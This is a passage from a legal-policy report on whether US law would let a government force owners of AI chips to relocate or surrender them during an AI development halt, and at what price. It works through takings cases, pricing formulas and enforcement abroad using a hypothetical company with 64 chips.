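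This could help a government that required existing chip owners to get an operating licence, since the Homewood owners also had their equipment before they needed permission to use it. But the waiver did not cover their transmitter, so *American Bond* is hard to read as deciding that owners had given up compensation for their equipment.

A company that signs a clause merely mentioning surrender could probably still claim compensation. A waiver would have to say plainly that the company gives up compensation for surrendered chips. Even then, the company could argue that it had no real choice, because most suppliers would have to include the same clause and it could not simply buy AI chips elsewhere.

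### Why notice does not settle the matter

Anthony Palazzolo's company bought waterfront land in Rhode Island in 1959. By 1978, when the company lost its corporate charter and the land passed to him, the state had restricted building on coastal wetlands. Officials refused to let him build, and Rhode Island's highest court held that he could not challenge rules already in force when he took ownership.

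The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*. Justice Kennedy (2001) wrote for a narrow majority that acquiring property after a regulation takes effect does not automatically bar a takings claim. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, quotes his warning that the state's rule would "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". Under that rule, a legislature could pass an extreme restriction and wait for property to change hands.

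The justices in the majority in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* disagreed about how much a buyer's knowledge of an existing restriction should still matter. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it should generally make no difference. O'Connor (2001) wrote that it remained relevant to whether the buyer's expectations were reasonable. Later decisions have mostly followed her. Palazzolo himself lost in 2005, when a Rhode Island judge weighed all the circumstances.

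In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the Guggenheims, who had bought a mobile-home park already subject to rent control. They lost largely because they had no good reason to expect the higher rents they could have charged without rent control, and because the purchase price had presumably reflected the restriction. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal or a similar one, and an article from the Federalist Society criticised it for leaving the effect of notice unresolved.

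*Palazzolo* and *McCutchen* concern different kinds of property, which explains their apparent conflict. Palazzolo's land had an owner before the restriction, and the state reduced that owner's rights. No bump stock existed before the 1986 machine-gun ban. Likewise, every owner of a chip made after a surrender clause took effect would have held it subject to the duty to give it up.

The distinction would matter for second-hand chips. Suppose the company already owned two servers when Congress passed the clause and sold them to the neighbour afterwards. The neighbour would know about the duty, but it could cite *Palazzolo* to argue that the original owner's objection survived the sale. The government would have a stronger case against a buyer of new servers, even if both firms had signed the same notice.

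Still, it cannot be enough for Congress to announce a limit before a product is made. Otherwise Congress could declare that every car built after next January belongs to the government on request. Two Supreme Court decisions restrict such attempts to redefine property.

In *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith* (1980), a buyer of a company's assets deposited the price, about $1.8 million, with a Florida court for the benefit of the company's creditors. The deposit earned more than $100,000 in interest, which a state law treated as the court clerk's income, although the clerk also charged a fee for handling the deposit. The law was in force before the buyer made the deposit, but the Supreme Court still found a taking. In *Monsanto*, the Court repeated the principle that a government may not turn private property into public property merely by declaring it so.

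In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property taxes, interest and penalties on her Minneapolis flat. The county sold it for $40,000 and kept the remaining $25,000, as Minnesota law allowed. The Court unanimously held that she could claim the surplus. It relied on a long tradition of returning such money and noted that Minnesota let other debtors keep any surplus. It reasoned that the state could not stop recognising a traditional property right only when doing so benefited its own finances.

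A chip owner could make a similar objection. The law would treat the company as the owner of its servers when it sold them, borrowed against them or paid tax on them, but not as their full owner once the government wanted them. The government could reply that Florida and Minnesota were simply keeping private money, while a surrender clause would reduce a danger. That reply would be more persuasive if officials destroyed or stored the chips than if they used them in a government data centre.

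### The 64 chips in four situations

A specific clause might require anyone holding chips above a stated performance threshold to deliver them within 120 days of a treaty taking effect. A vague one might let officials take any measure they consider necessary to prevent dangerous AI development. Either kind of clause could be used to require relocation or surrender, so a company that bought its servers after the clause became law could face four different situations.

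| | Relocation | Surrender |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific clause** | The government probably owes nothing for the servers. | The government may have to pay. |
| **Vague reservation of power** | The result depends on how much value the company loses. | The government probably owes market value. |

If a clause specifically requires relocation, *McCutchen* supports the argument that the company's title was limited from the start. If a court rejected that argument but treated relocation as regulation, the government could still argue under *Monsanto* that the company had no reasonable expectation of running its servers wherever it liked.

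The company would rely on Smith's 2025 ruling, because an order to deliver the servers could count as a physical taking if it made the company give up possession. Drafters could reduce this risk by letting the company rent a locked cage at the facility and keep the key, subject to inspection. The order would then be much easier to describe as a rule about where the company may use its property.

The outcome is hardest to predict when a clause specifically requires surrender. The company's $1 million claim would go to the Court of Federal Claims, which must follow *McCutchen*. That gives the government a real chance of paying nothing if the statute is valid and clearly covers the chips. But *McCutchen* did not decide whether Congress could reserve a right to take ordinary business equipment without paying, and the Supreme Court might see such a clause as an attempt to avoid compensation by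 redefining property. The company's weaker expectations would not help the government much, because the government would be taking the servers outright.

Anyone planning a halt would be unwise to assume that surrender is free. At $1 million for 64 chips, each chip is worth $15,625, so a million surrendered chips would cost about $15.6 billion.

The limited-title argument is much weaker if the government uses a vaguely worded power to order relocation, because a broad grant of authority does not normally change what an owner bought. If relocation counts as regulation, the government can still argue that the company entered a regulated market and should have expected some restrictions, as Monsanto should have before 1972. The government would probably win if the servers lost 30% of their value. If the halt banned nearly everything the company used them for and cut their value by 90%, the company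 would have a serious claim.

If the government took the servers under a vague power to require surrender, the company should usually be able to recover their market value. *Dames & Moore* is probably the government's best precedent, but the company's ownership of its servers, unlike the attachments in that case, would not depend on a revocable licence. If a court later found that officials had exceeded their powers, the company might still be able to claim compensation, because courts have recently been more willing to hear takings claims about unlawful federal action. In the bump-stock cases, the government conceded under one of these recent decisions that ATF's rule counted as authorised for a takings claim, even though the Supreme Court had struck it down.

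## May a government make this consent the price of a licence?

A buyer who understands a surrender clause can still challenge it, because the Constitution limits what a government may ask for in return for a permit. An unconstitutional condition is an unlawful demand that someone give up a constitutional right in return for a permit or benefit. For example, a state may require applicants for a driving licence to be able to drive, but not to promise to stop criticising the governor.

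The right at stake in a surrender clause is the right to be paid for property that the government takes. If the government promises market value for each chip, owners keep this right. The difficulty arises when the government promises nothing, or much less than the chips are worth.

### Dams on public rivers

The best precedent for such a clause concerns a dam across the Fox River at Appleton, Wisconsin. The dam dated from 1878, but its owners had never obtained the state permission that the law had required since 1841. By 1925, Wisconsin would grant a permit for an existing dam only if the owners agreed that the state or a municipality could buy the whole works after 30 years, on a year's notice. The buyer would pay the cost of rebuilding the structures in their current condition, plus a value for the site and flooding rights that officials had mostly fixed before granting the permit. The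 owners had to waive "all right to any further compensation".

The Fox River Paper Company and its co-owners applied without agreeing to these terms, and the state's commission refused to consider the application. They lost in the Supreme Court in *Fox River Paper Co. v. Railroad Comm'n* (1927). Justice Stone accepted a Wisconsin court's ruling that a riverside owner has no right to the water power of a navigable river until the state consents to a dam. He was willing to assume that the buyout terms went too far if the owners already had that right. Since they did not, accepting the terms was "the price which plaintiffs must pay" to keep their dam (*United States Reports, Volume 274*, 1928).

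The dam was 49 years old by then, so the decision could help a government that wants to license chips already in use. But its owners conceded that a dam without a permit was a public nuisance, whereas our company broke no law by buying and running its servers.

*U.S. v. Appalachian Power Co* (1940) arose from a similar dispute over a federal licence. A power company had started building a dam on the New River in Virginia after refusing the standard licence, which would have let the federal government take over the dam when the licence expired. The Supreme Court held that the company had to accept the licence or face an order against the dam. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the government might acquire the company's riverside rights for less than their value. Following *Fox River*, it called this the price of maintaining the dam.

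Both decisions depend on public control of navigable water. The Court explained in 1940 that nobody can own the flow of a navigable river. If the government had built its own dam at the same place, it would have owed fair value for the dry land it used, but nothing for the water power. The owners therefore risked losing value that came partly from a public river. Neither decision approved a transfer without compensation, because the owners were due a substantial payment for what they had built.

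The Court also assumed in *Appalachian* that accepting a licence would not stop the company from challenging its terms later, even if it had specifically agreed to them. This weakens the waiver argument from *American Bond*, the 1931 radio case. But the Court ruled on the takeover term at once, because the term affected how the company could finance the dam. A surrender clause would affect lending similarly, so an owner might be able to challenge it before a halt. An early ruling could also help officials by giving them time to redraft the clause.

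Forty-one states supported the power company. They warned that if Congress could acquire a dam this way, it could also demand mines, oil or farmland in return for permission to do business across state lines. The Court declined to rule on those possibilities, but a similar question came before it almost 75 years later in a case about raisins.

### Does the public own any part of a chip?

In *Horne*, the government tried to defend the raisin reserve by citing *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland had required oyster packers to hand over 10% of their empty shells or pay the equivalent in money, and the Supreme Court upheld this as a charge for the privilege of doing business.

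Writing for the Supreme Court, Chief Justice Roberts distinguished raisins from wild oysters. Wild oysters belonged to the state before anyone gathered them, so Maryland was charging for the use of a public resource. Raisins are private property, "the fruit of the growers' labor".

Like raisins, chips are private products sold at the market price. Public grants have helped to build some American chip factories, but paying for part of a factory doesn't make the government an owner of the chips it makes. The government could write a duty to surrender chips into the grant, which would bind the manufacturer, but that is different from claiming a public share in a chip that somebody else has bought.

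The public's interest in preventing dangerous AI development is a good reason to regulate chips, but it does not make the public their owner. A government can close an unsafe factory without acquiring the machines inside. Even for nuclear material, which is far more obviously hazardous than a computer, Congress promised to compensate owners for recapture after it allowed private ownership.

### A demand must fit the reason for the permit

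The Supreme Court has held that a government's power to refuse a building permit does not let it grant the permit on any terms it likes. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Court ruled for a family after officials said they could build a house by the beach only if the public could cross their land. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), it ruled for a landowner after an Oregon city demanded part of the property for flood control and traffic improvements.

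Justice Barrett restated the resulting two-part test in the Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024). The condition must have an "essential nexus", or close connection, to the government's reason for controlling the development, and it must be roughly proportionate to the harm the development would cause. If a new building will bring heavy traffic, the city can require the owner to give up some land to widen the road. But a planning commission cannot, in Barrett's example, grant a permit only if the owner lets it hold its annual holiday party in her back garden.

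In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the same test to demands for money. In *Sheetz*, it later held unanimously that the test applies to legislatures as well as officials. George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a small prefabricated house on his land, and the California courts had exempted the fee from the test because it came from legislation. The Court rejected that exemption but did not decide whether the fee itself was lawful. Congress therefore could not avoid the test merely by writing a surrender clause into a statute.

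These cases all concern land, and no court appears to have applied their test to AI chips. If one did, the connection would be easy to show for a clause that let officials store, monitor or destroy chips during a halt. It would be harder to show for a clause that let them use the chips for government work or sell them for revenue, which would be closer to the holiday party example.

Proportionality is harder to show, because our company would lose all 64 chips. The company could point out that the MIRI treaty would only require clusters of this size to be moved, which suggests that a halt doesn't require surrender. It could also offer to give up 48 chips and keep 16, which would put it outside the treaty's threshold. Officials could reply that if thousands of owners kept 16 chips each, somebody could later gather them into a large stock. That is a reasonable reply to the offer, but it doesn't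 explain why the company should lose title to chips that officials could monitor elsewhere.

The clause would also treat every owner above the threshold alike, regardless of how dangerous each one is. *Sheetz* left open whether a condition on a whole class of properties must be tailored as closely as a condition on a single property. In a separate opinion joined by two other justices, Justice Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had never prohibited fees based on reasonable formulas. Justice Gorsuch thought the same test should apply whether a condition affects one owner or many. A threshold based on computing capacity would be fairly easy to defend as a formula, since it measures what the chips could do in a prohibited training run.

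Justice Sotomayor pointed out in *Sheetz* that a court should first ask whether the demand would be a taking if the government imposed it directly. If relocation counts as ordinary regulation, the owner gives up no right to compensation by agreeing to it, and the government does not have to pass this test.

The Court was more permissive about inspections in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which concerned union organisers' access to farms. Roberts wrote that a government may require access to property as a condition of certain benefits, including a permit, licence or registration. He expected reasonable health and safety inspections to pass the test easily, and his examples included inspections of pesticides and nuclear material. The union access rule did not qualify because it was not connected to a benefit for the farms or a risk they posed to the public.

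This exception supports much of what a halt would require, such as making owners report serial numbers and admit inspectors. It may also help support a requirement to move chips to a site where inspection is practical. But it concerns access to property that the owner keeps, so it gives little support for requiring owners to surrender their chips.

### When there is no benefit to trade

A court may never reach the test of connection and proportion if the government has no benefit to offer in exchange. The court of appeals in *Horne* had compared the raisin reserve to a condition on a land-use permit, but the Supreme Court found that the growers received no government benefit in exchange for their raisins.

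The raisin reserve took 47% of the growers' crop in one year and 30% in the next. According to the syllabus in U.S. Reports, the government made the Hornes give up 47% "for the privilege of selling the rest". Government lawyers argued that growers who disliked this could sell their grapes for wine or juice. Roberts answered that a landlord does not lose the right to compensation just because he could stop being a landlord, and that the same was true of raisin sellers.

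Roberts also narrowed *Monsanto*, the pesticide data case. He described the benefit in that case as a permit to sell hazardous chemicals, and refused to treat "basic and familiar uses of property" the same way. *Takings Clause*, a summary of the raisin decision, quotes his comparison: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* notes that he relied on *Nollan*, where the Court had said that the right to build on one's own land could not "remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'".

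Sotomayor was the only justice who thought the reserve was not a physical taking. She read *Leonard* and *Monsanto* together as allowing a government to require sellers to give up some property rights to enter a regulated market. She also argued that a rule does not become a physical taking just because it requires owners to move their property.

Her second point, though made in dissent, may be useful for relocation. Some reserve raisins stayed in the handlers' own buildings, but the government had still taken them because it acquired title and decided what to do with them. With relocation, the chips leave the building, but the company keeps title and perhaps remote use. *Horne* doesn't settle the matter, because the company would still lose some control over its servers, but the company would be in a much better position than the growers were.

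### Four points at which to ask for consent

A government could ask for consent when it gives a subsidy, provides federal land, permits an export or licenses a large cluster, or when somebody buys a chip domestically. The table ranks these from the government's strongest legal position to its weakest for a clause that requires surrender for little or no payment. No court has ruled on such a clause, so the order is an inference from the cases above.

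| Rank | When the company consents | What the government provides | What the company can do if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepting a subsidy or federal land | Its own money or land | Pay full price and use a private site |
| 2 | Exporting chips | Permission to trade abroad | Sell or use the chips at home |
| 3 | Running a large cluster | Permission to use machines the company owns | Run 16 chips or fewer |
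| 4 | Buying chips at home | Permission to buy from a private seller | Go without the chips |

The government has the most convincing case for requiring this consent when it offers a subsidy or federal land in return, because it is giving up something of its own and the company can decline without losing access to chips. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. A lease for one of these sites could require the tenant to leave its chips under government control during a halt, much as an ordinary commercial lease can give the landlord rights over equipment on the premises.

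The clause should cover only what the government helped to provide. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule applied beyond the work the money paid for. That case was about free speech, but a company could make a similar objection if a subsidy for two of its eight servers gave the government a claim on all of them.

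A company could also argue that a supposed subsidy was really a penalty. Suppose Congress taxed every chip at $10,000 and refunded the tax to buyers who accepted the clause. A company that refused would owe $640,000 in tax on its 64 chips, with no refund. Courts seldom treat an ordinary tax as a taking, so the government might still win, but a grant from general funds would be much safer legally. Owners could still decline the grant, as airlines can decline a call-up contract.

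The government has more control over foreign trade than over domestic sales. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on importing low-grade tea and held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The permit cases about imported rifles relied on similar reasoning. If BIS may refuse an export because the chips could become dangerous abroad, a licence condition requiring their relocation when that danger grows is closely connected to the refusal.

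The Malaysian firm that buys the servers might not be able to bring a takings claim in an American court. In 2008 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim from a woman in Uzbekistan, who said that local authorities had demolished her café at the American embassy's request, because she had no substantial connection to the United States. A firm that buys from an American company under an American licence has a better argument that it has such a connection, so drafters should not count on the courts rejecting its claim on this ground.

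The best objection is that the condition is disproportionate. If Malaysia had joined the treaty and its inspectors could monitor the servers there, the firm could fairly ask why it should send the servers to the United States or give up title to them. Allowing the firm to move them within Malaysia instead would largely meet this objection. Requiring it to transfer title without payment would still be hard to justify, and might also look like a charge for the licence.

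**Running a large cluster.** A government can probably forbid large unmonitored clusters without paying their owners. In *Horne*, the Court repeated that owners of personal property may have to expect new rules that make it "economically worthless". Under *Nollan*, if refusing a permit would not be a taking, the government may instead grant it with a condition that serves the same purpose. A licence that requires the owner to move the chips to a monitored site during a halt fits this reasoning well, because monitoring removes the danger that justified the licence.

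Running a cluster ranks below exporting because the company wants to use its own servers in its own building, which is close to a "basic and familiar" use of property. *Fox River* does not help officials much either, because it concerned a public river and the cluster uses no similar public resource. Officials could argue that the company knew the threshold and could have stopped at 16 chips, which was a more realistic alternative than the raisin growers' option of making wine.

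That argument would support an order to move the servers or switch them off better than it would support surrender without payment. Officials could more easily justify surrender as a penalty for an owner who had hidden chips or defied a relocation order. The 1912 radio law similarly used forfeiture against people who operated without a licence.

*Horne* weighs most heavily against requiring this consent for domestic purchases. A company that buys a server from a private dealer only needs the government not to interfere, and buying business equipment is at least as ordinary as selling raisins. Congress could require a permit for the purchase, but that would not turn the purchase into a government benefit.

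The government's best reply is that a surrender clause, like pesticide regulation, would address a danger, so *Monsanto* might still apply. Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015), a legal commentary, points out that the raisin order was meant to steady prices rather than protect health. Roberts also limited his ruling on conditions with the words "at least in this case".

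This reply would be reasonable for chips sold in quantities that could support a prohibited training run. It is weaker for a buyer of one server with eight H100s. A single bottle of pesticide is toxic, but eight chips would need about four years to reach the treaty's upper limit, under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips. The government would also have to explain why a danger that justifies removing the chips also justifies refusing to pay for them.

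If a court rejected the condition, the government might have to pay compensation and might also be unable to fine owners who refused to comply. The Hornes turned away the trucks that officials sent for their raisins, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins they had failed to set aside, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court cancelled both after more than a decade of litigation, and the family did not have to pay first and sue for compensation later. A chip owner could likewise refuse to surrender its servers and raise the Takings Clause as a defence against the fine. That defence would be much harder if the condition promised market value, because the owner could dispute little except the amount.

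## Can the price of surrender be fixed in advance?

A law can fix the price of surrender years ahead, as Congress did for dams and subsidised ships. For the company with 64 chips, the price may matter more than the right to be paid. Compensation normally equals market value at the time of the taking. By then, an agreement to halt AI development may have made the servers almost worthless, so the company could win its case and recover very little.

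The simplest fixed price follows an accountant's schedule. If the company paid $2 million and the clause writes that off evenly over five years, the price after t years is:

price = $2 million × (1 − t/5)

After two years the government would owe $1.2 million, whatever had happened to the market.

### What two-year-old servers would sell for

In late 2026 that price would be too low. CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking cloud costs, puts a used H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, or $1.6 million to $2.2 million for 64. Complete used servers are cheaper. CloudZero estimates that new servers cost about 70% more than equivalent used ones, which implies roughly $1.3 million for all eight used servers. These figures are uncertain because, as *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) points out, published prices for used chips are mostly particular sellers' asking prices. A reasonable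 working estimate of the resale value is $1.6 million, which is $400,000 more than the company would receive under the schedule.

Old chips have held their value because computing power is scarce. The hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes a contract for A100s, the model before the H100, that runs until nine years after their launch. A five-year schedule would price those A100s at zero while customers were still paying to use them.

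The price depends heavily on the write-off period. If the servers were written off over three years, they would be valued at about $670,000 after two years. Meta writes off most of its servers over 5.5 years (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Over that period, the value after two years would be $1.27 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks chips probably last eight years or more, though he has an obvious interest in the answer (Multiplayer.it, *Le GPU non perdono valore*). An eight-year period would give $1.5 million.

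Experts would have struggled to choose a good price even a year in advance. Before late 2025, most people in the industry wrongly expected H100 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Used prices, however, have fallen sharply. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, before the drop.

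### What a halt would do to the price

No real halt to AI development has yet tested chip prices. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* notes that resale values stayed high in September 2026 after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. However, buyers had little reason to think a treaty was close.

A halt would remove the demand for chips for large training runs, and many owners might try to sell at once. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that older chips have too few buyers to absorb a glut, and that newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Chip rents rose in 2026, contrary to that forecast, but its reasoning about a glut would apply much better after a halt. People would still want chips to run existing models, though, and old chips could even gain value if the agreement also restricted the production of new ones.

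The servers' value might fall from $1.6 million to $1 million in a mild decline, or to $400,000 in a severe one. Both lower figures are assumptions.

### When the government has moved the market

Courts have dealt with this problem mainly where government action pushed prices up. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a 47-year-old steam tug that the government requisitioned in October 1942. Its owner had bought it from the Coast Guard that March for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. Officials offered him $9,000, but the Court of Claims awarded $15,500, including $5,000 that it attributed to wartime traffic and the government's need for vessels.

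The Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for any increase in value caused by its own special demand, an increase it called "hold-up value". It reversed the award because the lower court had not separated the effect of that demand from that of the general growth in harbour traffic. A chip owner could therefore be compensated for a price rise if AI companies caused the shortage, but not if officials caused it by buying up H100s for a government data centre. An expert witness would struggle to separate the two effects.

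If the government can ignore a price rise that it caused, it seems fair that it should also ignore a fall that it caused. Justice Powell wrote in a 1973 dissent that when the government takes neighbouring plots for one project, it may not profit from a price drop that the project caused. A 1970 federal law directs agencies buying land to disregard both kinds of change, but it covers only real property and gives owners no right to sue.

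Even if a court accepted this for chips, it would have to ask why the price fell. Some of the fall might come from buyers expecting the government to collect the chips, and the company could fairly ask the court to ignore that part. The rest might come from a lawful ban on large training runs, which would lower the servers' value even if the government never collected them.

For that second part, the government would probably cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950). In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that had stockpiled it for years. The legal ceiling price was 6.63 cents a pound. The company claimed 22 cents, and the Court of Claims awarded 15, partly for "retention value", meaning what the company could have earned by keeping the pepper until price controls ended.

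The Supreme Court allowed only the ceiling price. Nobody had known how long the war or the controls would last, so any estimate of a later price was a guess, and a premium would have rewarded owners who refused to sell. The pepper had reportedly cost the company 12.7 cents a pound, but that did not change the result. A chip owner who wanted payment for what the servers might earn after a halt would meet the same objections.

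But the pepper ceiling applied to every legal sale, and the Court allowed exceptions for owners who could prove special hardship. A surrender schedule would apply only when the government took the chips. The company could have sold its servers to anyone else for $1.6 million the week before, so *Commodities Trading* does not make $1.2 million the market price.

Powell's dissent came in *United States v. Fuller*, a case about an Arizona ranch. The owners held 1,280 acres outright and grazed cattle on 31,461 acres of federal land under revocable permits. When the government took 920 of their own acres for a dam and reservoir, they wanted the price to include the value the land gained from being used with the public pasture. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, five votes to four, that the government did not have to pay for value that came from permits it could revoke.

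Suppose the 64 chips were worth $1.3 million in a data centre with a revocable operating licence and $1 million anywhere else. Under *Fuller*, the government could argue that it owed only $1 million. It might even claim that, since it could have banned AI training, it owed only what the chips would be worth under such a ban. The majority spoke of not paying for value that the government "might have destroyed" by other means, but it declined to push that principle to its logical conclusion. It also stressed that the government owned the pasture, whereas the government would not own a private data centre.

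A clause could avoid much of this by valuing chips at an earlier date, for example at their average resale price over the 90 days before governments announced talks. The Comptroller General took a similar approach to ships in wartime, refusing to pay for increases in value that the emergency had caused after September 8, 1939. An advisory board of three judges preferred to look at the cause of each increase, whenever it occurred. A fixed date is easier to apply, though rumours of a treaty could move prices before it.

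### Prices that Congress fixed for dams and ships

As well as the dam itself, the takeover price under the Federal Power Act covers damage to property the owner keeps:

price = min(net investment, fair value) + damages

Net investment is the original cost plus later improvements, minus depreciation, surplus and certain reserves. These three deductions count only to the extent that the owner built them up from earnings above a fair return. The government must pay before it takes possession, according to the text of section 14 on OpenJurist.

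Even with a written formula, the government and the owner could disagree about the amounts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1954) concerned the first licence issued under the 1920 law, for a plant at Niagara Falls. After 20 years, the owner had to put half of its earnings above a 6% return into a reserve, which would reduce the takeover price. The Commission calculated that the reserve should hold $914,432 for 1941 to 1946, while the owner put the figure at $515,432.

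The whole difference came from $798,000 in payments and discounts that the company gave for water rights under New York law. The Commission believed the 1920 law had abolished those rights, so it refused to count the cost as an expense, which made the company's surplus look larger. The Court sided with the company, and Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the ruling would increase what the United States had to pay.

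A chip clause would be open to similar disputes unless it listed which costs count. If our company had also spent $300,000 on networking and installation, counting that spending would add $180,000 to the price after two years.

Deducting surplus earnings would also make the price depend on how the owner had used the chips. At $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips rented around the clock would bring in about $1.7 million a year before costs. A successful rental business might soon have a net investment close to zero, while a company that used identical servers for its own unprofitable research would be owed much more. A schedule based only on cost and age avoids this problem.

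The price of subsidised ships came closer to such a schedule. Under *46 USC Appendix 1212*, an owner received the ship's value, capped at its depreciated construction cost minus the depreciated subsidy, or at its scrap value if that was higher. Depreciation followed the tax schedule, and the pricing term bound every later owner. If a quarter of our company's $2 million had come from a subsidy, the same calculation would cap the price at $900,000 after two years.

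Congress wanted the terms settled by contract when an owner accepted aid, so that owners could not use public money to make wartime profits, according to a Senate report quoted in GAO's *Department of the Navy's T-AHX Hospital Ship program* (1983), a ruling by the government's chief auditor. Although the cap's wording mentioned any "purchase or requisition", the ruling found that it applied only to emergency acquisitions, so the Navy could pay more for converted ships in an ordinary purchase. A chip clause should say plainly whether its price applies to a voluntary sale before a halt.

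These rules would produce very different payments for the same 64 chips after two years:

| Resale value when the government collects | Fixed schedule | Lower of schedule and resale value | Higher of schedule and resale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million (no fall) | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| $1 million (mild fall) | $1.2 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| $400,000 (severe fall) | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $1.2 million |

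The "lower of" rule resembles the one for dams. It would protect a chip owner poorly, because the owner would lose in both a shortage and a price collapse. The "higher of" rule would be the easiest to defend in court and the most expensive.

After a severe fall in chip prices, the company would be $800,000 better off surrendering its servers under a plain schedule than selling them. Owners would then come forward, and officials would have fewer chips to search for. But speculators could also buy cheap chips after the announcement and surrender them, so the government should pay the scheduled price only to people who held the chips beforehand.

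### Pricing a move instead

Relocation should cost far less, since the company keeps its servers. Ship law is again a model. When the government needs to use a ship but not own it, *Title 46* of the U.S. Code requires officials to offer a charter at a rate that justly compensates the owner, and to return the ship in equally good condition apart from ordinary wear. Owners who dispute the amount have a right to a 75% advance, as in the 1918 telephone takeover.

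If moving the servers took two weeks, the company would lose about $65,000 in rental income at $3 an hour per chip. If restrictions at the new site also cut the servers' value by the $300,000 assumed earlier, the total loss would be about $365,000, compared with $1 million if the government took the servers and paid nothing. A clause could fix a daily payment for the time the servers are switched off, and perhaps a separate sum for the restrictions.

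### What buyers would pay for chips with a clause

At a 10% risk of unpaid surrender, a buyer who cares only about the average outcome would offer up to $120,000 less for servers worth $1.2 million, or $1,875 less per chip. The reduction would be smaller if the halt itself would sharply lower the servers' market value. If they would be worth only $400,000 after the announcement, unpaid surrender would cost the company a further $400,000, and a 10% chance of that loss would reduce the offer by up to $40,000.

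If relocation cost $365,000, the reduction would be about $36,500. If the government promised the scheduled $1.2 million, buyers who feared a severe fall might pay more for chips with the clause than without it. A small company whose servers are most of what it owns would probably want a bigger discount than these averages, because it could not easily survive the loss.

### Schedule, deposit or insurance

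With a fixed price schedule, the company bears the risk that chips become scarce and the government bears the risk that prices collapse. The company also has to trust that the government will have the money to pay. For a million two-year-old H100s, Congress would have to appropriate $18.75 billion around the time the halt began.

A refundable deposit, like the one shops charge on bottles, needs no public money. The company might pay an extra $400,000 when it buys the servers and get it back when it surrenders them or proves that they no longer work. But the refund is the company's own money, so the company still bears the whole loss of the servers, as well as the cost of tying up its cash. An owner whose servers were still worth $1 million would rather forfeit $400,000 than hand them over. The deposit would work only after the servers had lost most of their value, and one large enough to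 work sooner would put many buyers off.

Insurance would turn an uncertain loss into a known cost. The policy could state in advance how much it would pay, much as the ship law allows for an agreed valuation if a chartered vessel is lost. The premium for a 10% risk of losing $1.2 million would be at least $120,000, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

Insurers can usually pay claims because few customers suffer a loss at the same time, but a halt would affect all of them at once. An insurer that covered 1,000 such companies would collect $120 million and owe $1.2 billion. Ordinary property policies usually exclude government seizure for much the same reason. The government would probably have to cover losses above some limit, as it has done for terrorism insurance since 2002, which would put most of the risk back on taxpayers. The cover would also have to last for the chips' working life,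 because an insurer that could cancel each year would do so as soon as treaty talks began.

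## Would courts and tribunals abroad uphold the terms?

Fixing a price does not help officials who cannot obtain the chips. Suppose the American company sold its eight servers to the Malaysian firm. The firm accepted a surrender clause as a condition of the export licence but refuses to comply when a halt begins. A Malaysian court would probably refuse to enforce the American rule. It would be more willing to help an owner recover its servers, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns them.

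The firm may also be able to claim compensation outside the United States. If it loses the servers outright, its knowledge of the clause would probably matter less there than under American law.

### Why courts refuse to enforce another state's laws

English courts will not hear a claim that enforces "a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign state", a rule the Court of Appeal set out in *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Galleries Limited* (2007). They do not collect another government's fines or taxes, or exercise its sovereign powers for it. Many other countries have a similar rule. Malaysian judges draw heavily on English common law, although modern English decisions do not bind them.

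A $4 million fine from BIS for keeping the servers would be penal, so BIS could not expect a Malaysian court to collect it. An order to move the servers would not be a punishment, but a court could still see it as an exercise of American governmental power.

The firm's signature on the licence condition might not change this. In the Spycatcher case, the British government sued in Australia over the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer, relying on a duty of confidentiality that came partly from contract. In 1988 the High Court of Australia refused to enforce the duty because the British government was seeking to protect its interests as a government. The Court of Appeal later described the Australian test as helpful and practical. An American claim based on a surrender clause would meet the same objection, since a halt is meant to protect the public rather than to recover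 a trader's goods.

English judges used similar reasoning to reject Equatorial Guinea's claim for losses from protecting itself against an alleged coup plot. They considered the defence of a state to be a basic function of government.

Regulators sometimes succeed in foreign courts. An Australian court let a receiver for the US Federal Trade Commission pursue the proceeds of a credit card fraud because the receiver wanted to compensate the victims. A halt would have no comparable victims, so American officials would find it hard to rely on this decision.

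### A smuggled carving and a set of ancient jars

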